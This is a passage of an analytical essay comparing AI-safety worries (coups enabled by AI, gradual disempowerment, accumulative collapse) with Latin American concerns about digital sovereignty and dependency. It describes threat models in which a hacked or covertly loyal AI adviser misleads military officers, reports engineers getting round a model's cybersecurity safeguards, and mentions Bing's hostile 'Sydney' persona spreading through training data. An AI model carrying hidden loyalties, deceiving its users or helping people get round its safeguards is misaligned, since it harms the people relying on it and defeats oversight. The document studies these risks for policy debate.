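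People also disagree about whether such AI is coming. The paper cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate for human-level AI fell between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. It argues only that such AI is likely enough to arrive within five or ten years that we should prepare for it. Someone who expects it in 2080 could accept every step of the argument and still think Congress has more urgent priorities.

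Davidson and colleagues are less clear about how large the risk is. They call it "alarmingly high" in their conclusion, but state in a footnote that they make no claim about how many people would seek power this way. Without some idea of that number, the risk is hard to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for arguments of this kind. It argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues pass this test on the mechanism, because much of their report is about the failure of correction.

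*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes the assumption that AI development will keep concentrating, and argues that the idea of one dominant developer is already out of date. It argues that builders now get better results by combining models and tools well than by training one ever-larger model, and that open-source work continues outside any company's control. Governments also have a reason to keep several suppliers in business, since a government with only one capable supplier has no bargaining power. This argument may well be right about the market for AI products, but it is less convincing about frontier models, which very few companies can afford to develop and which a coup leader would care about most.

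### One project or several

There have been serious calls in the United States for a single AI project, despite the risks. A congressional commission, for example, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) covers the arguments for and against centralising work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Davidson and Hadshar wrote this piece as well, so it is not independent support for the coup report, though it treats the other side seriously.

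The best argument for a single Western AI project is that it would have no Western rival to race. It could spend longer on safety and, most importantly, pause when AI was about to become more capable than people, which is when safety work would be most valuable.

Suppose each AI project independently had a 5% chance of producing a system that nobody could control. The total risk would be 5% with one project and about 23% with five. The real numbers are unknown, and the chances would not be independent, because companies copy one another's methods and mistakes. Still, the number of projects matters if one failure is enough to end in disaster.

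Forethought thinks the safety gain from replacing racing companies with a single project could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still compete for computing power and prestige, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have an incentive to look for faults in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Nobody knows whether these incentives would outweigh the pressure to hurry.

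Competition with China makes it harder to judge whether a merger would reduce racing. The smaller the United States' lead, the more it has to rush, so a merger that sped up American development could reduce racing by giving the country time to slow down later. This works only if China does not respond. China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan to slow American development. A government that had created a single project to beat China might also find it politically impossible to pause once it was ahead.

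Forethought concludes that a single AI project could make theft either more or less likely. The project would have fewer systems to defend and government experts to help defend them. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller companies combined. Instead of creating a single project, the US government could require strict security from every company.

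The main argument against a single AI project is that competition protects everyone else. Competing companies have experts who can recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best products or lose customers, so outsiders get access to powerful AI fairly soon. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably also be closer to the government, since the president would no longer divide his attention among several companies. These conditions would make a coup easier and a hidden loyalty harder to detect.

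A well-designed project could reproduce some of these benefits. For example, it could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that would adapt them and compete to sell them. But the project or the government could drop these rules once it had enough power, whereas a company cannot choose to stop facing real competitors.

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but says nobody should be confident either way. The conclusion depends heavily on Forethought's estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many safety advocates' estimates. Forethought acknowledges that a high enough risk of AI takeover or of weapons spreading could reverse its conclusion.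 Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% could read the same arguments, agree that unchecked power is dangerous, and still reasonably want one project because they consider misaligned AI a greater danger.

High costs alone need not force AGI development into one project, though some people think they will and that the debate is therefore pointless. Forethought argues that if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two projects could split the revenue and each still cover its costs. If training cost $100 billion and customers paid $250 billion, two companies would get $125 billion each. In practice, competition would probably lower prices and shrink the total. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective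 computation.

International control is another possibility. In the Forethought note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively thinks such a project would be feasible and desirable. It would at least put more than one government in charge. MacAskill describes the note as unfinished and says he does not plan to pursue the question, so it is better evidence that safety advocates are considering the idea than that they have worked it out.

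### Concentration as a point of failure

A small number of suppliers can also be dangerous even if none of them wants power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a few models, mostly American and Chinese, now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. The report is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Of the AI models that Epoch AI considered notable in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

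Suppose a hospital in Recife and a bank in Bogotá buy their software from different local companies, both of which build on the same American model. A fault in the model could affect both on the same day, and they might not know until then that they shared a supplier. Moving one of them to another developer's model would help, but perhaps less than expected, because separately developed models sometimes process information in similar ways and share the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are also a problem for the plan to protect armies by having them buy AI from several suppliers.

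Shared faults and power concentration need different remedies. If everyone in the region downloaded the same open-weight model, no company could cut off their access, but a single fault in the model could still affect them all.

Bengio and colleagues also warn about racing among both governments and companies. Having more companies could reduce shared faults but increase racing, so the report is not a simple case for breaking up the big developers.

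The report's contents page lists labour markets and human autonomy as systemic risks but has no separate section on market concentration. In a foreword, however, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the edition reviews concentration of power. The editors had narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, so the omission doesn't show that they consider concentrated markets harmless. Davidson and Hadshar both belong to the report's writing group. A handful of people have written much of safety advocates' work on concentrated power.

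### Whose disempowerment

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mostly about a country losing control of its own government, and it treats other countries mainly as further victims. It warns that after a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future, the new rulers could go on to dominate the rest of the world. They might stop other countries from developing powerful AI, invent weapons as decisive as nuclear ones, or make their own economy grow faster than everyone else's. Chile or Peru could do very little about this, even with excellent courts and free elections.

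The safeguards mostly protect citizens of the country that builds the AI. Davidson and colleagues also suggest sharing some capabilities with trusted foreign governments, spreading decisions through international agreements, and supporting frontier development and chip supply in more than one country. A sovereignty critic would probably welcome the last proposal. But a government with no frontier developer is unlikely to be the one deciding which foreign governments count as trusted.

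One of their more speculative rules shows the difference in viewpoint. Fully autonomous weapons could have a hard ban on firing at domestic citizens, so that an army could use them only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems. This is a sensible protection against a coup, but it doesn't protect people in a country where a foreign army might use those weapons.

Forethought expects a single project to disempower "the rest of the world" by giving it worse access to advanced AI. The phrase may include Americans outside the project as well as foreigners. Forethought treats the rest of the world mainly as customers, who do better when several companies compete to serve them. Noronha would object that people can be well served as customers and still live in an algorithmic colony.

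Bengio and colleagues come closer to the sovereignty critics' question when they point out that a system built in one country can do harm in another. They warn that international coordination, which could help with such harms, limits national sovereignty and makes it harder for countries to adapt rules to their own circumstances. They make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how to resolve this conflict.

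*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One comment it prints, apparently from a participant, describes the global South as "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the North, because institutions with better AI can decide and react faster than those without. Another objects that practical safeguards address safety but not competition. These are individual remarks rather than findings, but the second is a reasonable criticism of much AI safety work. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't lower its price or make it easier for a ministry to stop using it.

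A country without a frontier developer could also suffer an AI-enabled coup of its own. In one of the coup report's scenarios, most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. This could work even if the adviser was built abroad. A Latin American defence ministry could partly protect itself by buying from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person controls the system. Checking a foreign model for hidden loyalties would be much harder, because the developer holds the training data and can refuse to hand it over.

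The US Congress might be able to force the developer to open its records. If Congress, the courts and independent auditors all did their jobs, Americans would be much safer from a coup. But the developer could still dictate terms to a ministry in Lima with the US government's full approval.

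## The argument that both groups fear the same loss of control

A ministry in Lima that must accept whatever terms a foreign developer offers has lost some control over its own work. Some people who work on AI safety in Brazil argue that this is an early, local case of a loss of control that could happen to everyone.

The argument builds on the idea of gradual disempowerment. A country can lose control of its own affairs through a series of sensible purchases, without an invasion or even a threat. Humanity could perhaps lose control of the economy, culture and the state in much the same way, without any machine attacking anyone. Latin Americans have been describing the first process for decades, as dependency, lock-in and the erosion of sovereign decisions, and AI would speed it up. On this view, people who worry about sovereignty and people who worry about superintelligence fear the same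 thing and differ mainly over when they expect it.

The argument comes with a suggestion to treat foreign ideas as Brazilian modernists of the 1920s treated European culture. They thought a Brazilian artist should neither copy it nor refuse it, but devour it and make something new, which they called antropofagia, or cannibalism. The poet Oswald de Andrade put this as "Tupi or not Tupi", a pun on Hamlet and the name of an Indigenous people. In AI safety, copying would mean sending talented Brazilians to work on other people's questions in London or San Francisco, and refusing would mean dismissing catastrophic risk as a foreign obsession. MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás, is closer to the modernists' approach. It takes the standard foreign technique of attacking a model with harmful requests, applies it in Portuguese as well as English, and checks whether the model protects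 some minority groups better than others.

Gradual disempowerment looks like a good candidate for the same treatment because it concerns taxes, jobs and officials, which sovereignty critics already write about. Whether it is the same danger as dependency depends on how disempowerment is supposed to happen.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because their work is needed. A government builds schools because it needs skilled workers to tax, and a company pays wages because it needs someone to do the work. This second kind of influence is easier to overlook because nobody has ever had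 to live without it, but the paper treats it as the more important of the two.

In the United States, payments for labour have stayed near 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Because people do most of the producing and buying, the economy supplies them with goods such as coffee even if nobody in the supply chain cares whether they get them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI did nearly all intellectual work better and more cheaply, workers would have no obvious other work to move to. As their wages disappeared, they would lose their influence as consumers too.

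Gradual loss of control could happen without any company wanting it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk taxonomy, classes it as unintentional and as the product of many agents. A firm that makes a human approve every decision could lose business to one that doesn't. Students would hesitate to spend years learning a profession that AI may soon take over, and employers would hesitate to train them, which would make replacement even more attractive. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, good wages in the early years would be little evidence of good wages later.

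In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments while AI systems increasingly decide what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy appears to be booming.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. An ideology spreads only if people repeat it, and one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which roughly limits how harmful a successful idea can be. AI systems could write, recommend and even consume cultural material themselves, so an idea could spread without doing its human audience any good. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and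 a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but the harm was small, people noticed the problem, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

The argument about the state is the strongest of the three because it can be compared with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues both make this comparison. Davidson and colleagues worry about a leader who exploits such conditions to seize power. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, nobody has to seize power. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to draft them, and eventually what the existing law means, so elected officials decide less and less even though elections continue.

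Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and gave people the money, the problem would shift elsewhere. Citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state, so they have less leverage over it and it has more over them. A state that protects its people from manipulative AI-made media gets to decide what they may see. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the state, but would also leave it more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions. Companies that profit from automation can also spend money to influence both politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

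This is the least certain part of the argument. The same connections between the economy, culture and the state also carry good influences, and the paper offers no way to estimate whether these would outweigh the harmful ones. It calls the risk substantial and quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result at 50%. That figure is one person's judgement, not a measurement.

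Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect AI to do, so a powerful movement against it could form long before most jobs had gone. The Brazilians behind the Letter for Digital Sovereignty are a small example of the resistance he thinks these scenarios leave out.

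His criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene and list many ways to do so, from taxes on AI revenue to limits on what AI systems may own. But they doubt that these measures would last. The more money a rule costs people, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that adopts such rules may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

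### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route to disaster. Kasirzadeh calls a risk accumulative if smaller harms build up and weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A decisive risk, by contrast, is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

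Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and smaller nations must join one or risk isolation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, nobody knows which information to trust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

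Sovereignty critics may find this account more useful than gradual disempowerment, because the harms they already work on are among the causes of the catastrophe. Someone who fights police surveillance in São Paulo would be reducing existential risk without changing their work or thinking about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh wants the two fields to work together for this reason. She proposes that central international bodies monitor the most advanced AI development while a network of sector regulators watches for accumulating harms, as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system. A Latin American country could run its part of that network without owning a frontier model.

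The "cannot recover" part of the claim is difficult to defend, because civilisations have collapsed before and people rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but much of what it disrupted came back, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Her argument better supports the weaker claim, which she also considers, that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe of some kind.

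Her scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment because the power stations, markets and hospitals stop working in 2040. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which these might all work extremely well, but people no longer have much say in what they are used for.

### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, build a theory on the rentier comparison. They think powerful organisations invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil weakens the first reason. AI could weaken both, by replacing workers and by making it easier to watch a population and put down an uprising.

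But the record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that Oman's rulers had more reason to fear a revolt. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

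Drago and Laine stress that Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. A government hoping to copy it would therefore need good institutions before the AI money arrived. They expect diversifying the economy, the other standard remedy, to be less attractive this time, because AI, unlike oil, does not run out. They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI and the companies around it. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the AI share approaches the oil states' figures, the curse is probably taking hold.

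In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader rejected the standard story about oil states and thought that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerously capable. The reader expected such systems to escape human control and found it hard to worry about jobs. But comparing AI to oil does not require a fear of extinction. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* makes the same comparison while warning against letting hypothetical scenarios distract people from present problems, and it proposes making AI available to everyone as a remedy.

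### When the AI companies are in another country

An oil state at least owns the oil. Most Latin American governments would be customers for AI, and the profits would arise somewhere else.

Suppose the workers of a country earn $200 billion a year. Its government collects $60 billion in taxes on their wages and spending, and $40 billion from other sources. Companies then buy AI from a foreign supplier and dismiss workers who together earned $50 billion. They pay the supplier $20 billion and keep the remaining $30 billion as profit. The government loses $15 billion in taxes on the workers and, if it taxes profits at 25%, recovers $7.5 billion. Its revenue falls from $100 billion to $92.5 billion, just as many people need unemployment benefits. A 10% tax on payments to the supplier would bring in $2 billion more, unless the supplier raised its prices to cover it.

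If the dismissed workers found equally good jobs, most of this problem would disappear, as it has after earlier waves of automation. The example assumes they don't, because the disempowerment argument is about that case.

The finance minister now has to save money, so she hires the same supplier to run tax collection, benefits and part of the police. The decision is defensible, because the AI makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces and costs less. But ten years later, nobody in the tax office remembers how to assess a large company without the AI. If the government decides to tax the supplier more heavily, it will need the supplier's system to calculate the bill.

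In *Caught in the AI crossfire* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), Guilherme Schneider, who advises governments on cybersecurity and digital policy, describes how a police contract might go. A Latin American government under pressure over crime accepts generous credit from a Chinese or Western consortium to install facial recognition and crime prediction software. The maps and dashboards look modern, but when civil society groups ask about false matches or political surveillance, officials tell them the code is a trade secret. If the government challenges the system, it risks losing its financing, technical support and future updates.

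So far the main problem is dependency. The government has lost bargaining power to the supplier and to the supplier's home government, which might restrict the service. Citizens have also lost the officials who might have listened to them or refused a bad order.

But the fictional country has not become a rentier state, because it has no AI profits to live on. With less money coming in, it depends more on its remaining taxpayers. The rentier problem would appear first in the supplier's home country, where taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on workers. An electrician in Ohio might lose influence over his government in a way that an electrician in Lima would not, at least while Peru cannot live on rents from its own mines or data centres. The sovereignty critics' usual division between a powerful North and a dependent South does not account for this possibility.

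Now suppose the supplier's executives have also handed more and more of their work to AI systems, because their competitors did. These systems set prices, deal with customers, lobby politicians and design the next version of the product. The benefits system in our country stops paying 40,000 pensioners. The minister calls the company, but nobody there can explain the decision or is confident about reversing it, since other systems now depend on it. The minister has no control over her pension system, and no person in California has gained that control. The example becomes gradual disempowerment in the full sense only at this point.

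### Where the two dangers differ

Dependency and gradual disempowerment share some features. In both, each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, turning back becomes harder, and people keep formal authority, such as a minister's power to sign contracts, after they have lost practical control. The differences are easier to see side by side.

| Danger | Who loses power | Who gains it | How | Can people reverse it? |
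|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Governments, firms and citizens of customer countries | Foreign suppliers, their home governments and local intermediaries | Leaving gets more expensive and local skills decline | Yes, at a cost, while alternatives exist |
| The intelligence curse | Ordinary people, including those in supplier countries | Owners of AI and the governments that tax them | The powerful no longer need people's work | Perhaps, if institutions are strong beforehand |
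| Gradual disempowerment | Eventually almost everyone | AI systems, with perhaps no human group in control | Competition rewards replacing people | Less and less, and in the end probably not |
| Accumulative collapse | Everyone | Nobody for long | Harms build up until a shock brings society down | Not after the collapse |

Under dependency, somebody in Seattle or Washington gains whatever Brazil loses, and those who gain can be named, taxed or taken to court. Kulveit and colleagues go beyond the worry that AI will concentrate power among a few people and consider the possibility that people as a whole may lose it. They argue that even owning capital may not be enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly, citing English landowners, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

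If two people share a fear, the same solution should reassure both. If Brazil built its own frontier model, ran it on its own chips, and used it to replace most of its civil servants, a critic who objects to foreign control would have most of what he wanted. A safety advocate who worries about gradual disempowerment would see very little improvement, because AI would still have replaced the officials. Grohmann would probably still object too, since he asks whether workers and communities control the technology. Popular sovereignty is therefore closer to the concern about gradual disempowerment than Lula's version of sovereignty is, though Grohmann mostly has human bosses and owners in mind.

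The dangers also differ in whether outside help is available. A country that regrets its choice of supplier can switch to another, hire experts from abroad, or learn from countries that kept their own systems. If every country had let the relevant skills disappear, there would be no one outside to ask. Dependency therefore looks more like a condition in which ordinary remedies still work than a small version of disempowerment.

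The two fears can even lead to opposite policies. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the main reasons governments will hand more decisions to AI. A government that automates quickly to keep up with Washington or Beijing adds to this pressure in the name of sovereignty. If it keeps people in charge instead, it may become poorer and weaker than its rivals, and they warn that the countries whose people have the least control could end up with the most powerful economies. In the worst case, a country would have to choose between being independent of foreigners and being governed by its own people.

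The claim that the two groups fear the same thing is therefore too strong. Dependency could lead to gradual disempowerment, and a country where that was happening would have good reason to worry about both. But the United States could be gradually disempowered without depending on any foreign supplier, and a country could depend heavily on foreign companies for fifty years while people still ran those companies.

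### Whether the alliance needs identical fears

A farmer worried about his well and a biologist worried about frogs can both oppose a mine without agreeing on what is wrong with it. They may disagree when the mining company offers to pipe in water for the farmer.

In the case of the finance minister's contract, both groups could ask her to keep enough trained staff to collect taxes without the AI, and to make sure the ministry can take its records elsewhere. Sovereignty critics would want this so that the government could leave the supplier, and safety advocates would want it so that people could still notice mistakes and overrule the system. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how many major decisions AI systems make, and the Rede pela Soberania Digital wants a yearly report on the Brazilian state's technological dependence. One survey of ministries could cover both. The groups might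 stop agreeing when Brazil had to decide whether to spend the next billion on a national model.

Schneider gives the critics a more immediate reason to care about the race between the AI powers, which safety advocates already oppose. He argues that it erodes the autonomy of countries that never joined it. Washington presses its allies to adopt its chip export controls and standards, while Beijing supports companies that sell surveillance and smart-city systems abroad. A Latin American government that only wanted a better-run port can find that its supplier answers to one side and that a diplomatic quarrel could interrupt updates. Talk of a race also makes a leader who wants to settle the rules first look naive, and it draws attention away from shared dangers, including accidents and the concentration of power in a few companies and security agencies.

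People can accept this argument without believing in gradual disempowerment, or even in superintelligence. A critic in Bogotá could want less racing among AI developers because it narrows Colombia's choices, while a safety advocate in London could want the same thing because racing makes developers careless.

Schneider's evidence consists of scenarios, though, and badly written contracts cause some of the damage in them. A police force could sign away access to its own data even without rivalry between great powers. The sense of urgency can also push the region towards joining in. Latin American Post warns that countries that hesitate may soon be choosing between leftovers, which supports a regional strategy but could also persuade an impatient minister to sign quickly.

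The rivalry also has some advantages for countries outside it. Schneider thinks middle powers can exploit the race, and suggests Brazil could become a regional centre for responsible AI and a bridge between countries that make the technology and countries that use it. Brazil gets better terms from an American supplier when a Chinese one is also bidding. A sovereignty critic might therefore want the United States and China to slow down, but would have good reason to worry if either dropped out.

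## Why the two groups distrust each other

People with different fears can work together if each side believes the other is sincere, but many Latin American critics doubt that safety advocates are. They complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, that warnings about powerful AI serve as advertising for it, that safety rules favour the firms that can afford to comply, and that the safety movement shares funders, staff and beliefs with the companies. Critics often make these complaints together, but each needs a different answer, and some are much better founded than others.

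Safety advocates who stay away from the sovereignty movement do so mostly because they doubt it can change much. They seldom accuse it of bad faith.

### Catastrophe and present harms

The displacement thesis is the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. *Nature*'s editors made a well-known version of this claim in 2023, when they urged people in an editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial in order to dispute it.

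Attention to superintelligence could plausibly take attention away from harms that software already causes. If the only reporter covering AI at a newspaper in Bogotá spends the month on superintelligence, she cannot spend it on the software that wrongly cut off somebody's benefits. A foundation with one grant to give and a congressional committee with one free afternoon face the same choice.

In *A hombros de ¿delirantes?*, Movia (2023), an Argentine at the foundation InternetBolivia.org, suggests a motive for appealing to longtermism, the view that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He calls it a very useful philosophy for answering critics who point out that AI is already causing serious problems.

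In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the thesis. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not pick them to fit the results. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks, or all about AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

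Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. In May they rated how likely each one was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In June they rated all three.

The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase was not significant once the researchers had adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the displacement thesis were right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In June, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

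One result does favour the thesis. In May, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In June the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. The June study was larger and probably deserves more weight, though it was not an exact repeat. Each May participant rated at most one statement of each kind, while June participants rated them all, and half the May sample was British.

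Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes limits the claim, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, is less careful and treats the matter as settled. But it makes a good point about bias. Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was hardly trying to help safety advocates.

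The experiments don't show how funders divide money between risks. A participant can rate two risks nine out of ten each, but a foundation has to choose how to split its budget. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some people to rank risks, which is closer to a real trade-off, but their published test of the thesis relies on the ratings. Five headlines also can't represent years of news coverage or show which stories editors dropped to make room for ones about AI catastrophe.

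We also can't assume Latin Americans would respond as the Americans and Britons did. A reader in Recife might see a warning about superintelligence as a quarrel among foreigners and ignore it. Or she might see it as one more thing foreign companies are about to do to her, and also worry more about what those companies are doing now. To find out, someone would have to run the experiment in Latin America, preferably with headlines from the local press.

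The region's own record is better evidence on funding and political attention, and it does not fit the thesis well. The AI bills and laws in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia all follow the European Union's AI Act, which mostly deals with harms from AI in use. None of them has a provision about losing control of AI. The national science councils fund plenty of AI research but have no identifiable budget lines for AI safety. There has been so little talk of catastrophe in Latin America that it probably has not displaced much. The thesis could still be true of Washington or London, or of international summits where discussion of extinction delays the issues that a Peruvian delegate wants to raise.

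Safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, argue that messages about extinction have produced no lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story connects to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers tested which messages work in a campaign, not whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. But if extinction stories move so few people, they probably don't draw much public attention away from those harms.

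### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product might be too dangerous to release is also saying that the product is very powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that promises of AGI follow an ordinary commercial logic. It cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos model to a group of organisations concerned with critical infrastructure, because the model could find serious security holes, some of them decades old, in the core of the Linux operating system. According to Correio Braziliense's *Anthropic lança versão de IA com capacidade de identificar vulnerabilidades* (2026), Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called this fear-based marketing and said it served to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small elite.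 He compared Anthropic to someone who says he is about to drop a bomb on you and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million.

Altman is a questionable source because he sells a rival product and his own company has done much the same. In 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because of possible misuse, then released it later that year. People who remember GPT-2 have some reason to be sceptical about Mythos.

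But a warning that is good for business can also be true. The people who maintain Linux can check whether a model can find security holes in it. Correio Braziliense interviewed two Brazilian specialists who took the danger seriously. Arthur Igreja, who writes and speaks about technology, thought attackers could cause a "hecatombe" (a catastrophe) if they got hold of such a model. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a cybersecurity researcher, expected that breaking into essential systems would soon require little technical knowledge. Both were commenting on the news and had not tested the model, so their comments show little more than that people outside the company share the worry.

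A better reply to the claim that the warnings are advertising is that they have been bad for Anthropic's business. The public version of the model, Fable 5, passes requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, which probably annoys some paying customers. *Casa Branca proíbe uso de nova IA da Anthropic por estrangeiros* (Garattoni, 2026), in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, reported that in June 2026 the White House barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Anthropic took it offline. Amazon engineers had apparently found a way around the model's safeguards that would let people use it in cyberattacks.

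Some precautions also benefit the company that takes them, though. Fable 5 cost twice as much as its predecessor. Correio Braziliense suggests that the higher price might discourage indiscriminate use, and it would also bring in more money.

The charge of marketing is also weak against people who have no model to sell. Davidson and colleagues put the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup, a claim those companies would be unlikely to fund as marketing.

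### Rules that only large firms can afford

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that are meant to restrain them. Suppose a safety law requires an audit that costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up in Medellín with $10 million in revenue would spend half. The large company might privately welcome the law even if it complained in public.

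In *A propósito de las cruzadas tecnológicas en América Latina*, the Argentine professor Malacalza (2025) describes how companies get into a position to shape rules by lobbying intrusively, recruiting public officials, and setting up think tanks and training courses for legislators. Technical complexity also helps them, because they can claim that nobody else really understands the market. He calls the result a "zombie democracy", in which technical committees under corporate influence make the decisions. His examples concern hate speech, privacy and competition, and he does not discuss what AI safety rules would cost. He therefore gives good grounds for suspicion about who writes the rules, but not for the more specific claim that AI safety rules would crush small competitors.

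His argument still applies to safety advocates. They want governments to take expert advice on frontier models, and a large share of the experts work for the companies.

Their best answer is a compute threshold, which applies the strictest duties only to developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Latin America has so few GPUs that a threshold set near the frontier would, for now, exempt every developer in the region and bind only large foreign companies. Sovereignty critics might strongly favor such a law.

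None of the region's AI bills contains such a threshold. They generally follow the European approach of sorting AI systems by the risk of their use. A small Peruvian firm that sells software for screening job applicants can therefore face demanding duties, while the foreign developer of the underlying model may face fewer. Rules about present harms could thus burden local companies more than rules about catastrophe would. That is not a reason to drop them, since wrongly rejecting an applicant does the same harm whatever the size of the firm.

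A computing threshold will not end the suspicion. Developers keep getting better models from less computing power, so legislators would have to revise the figure, and each revision would give lobbyists another chance to influence it. Slowdowns raise the same suspicion because they could protect whoever is ahead.

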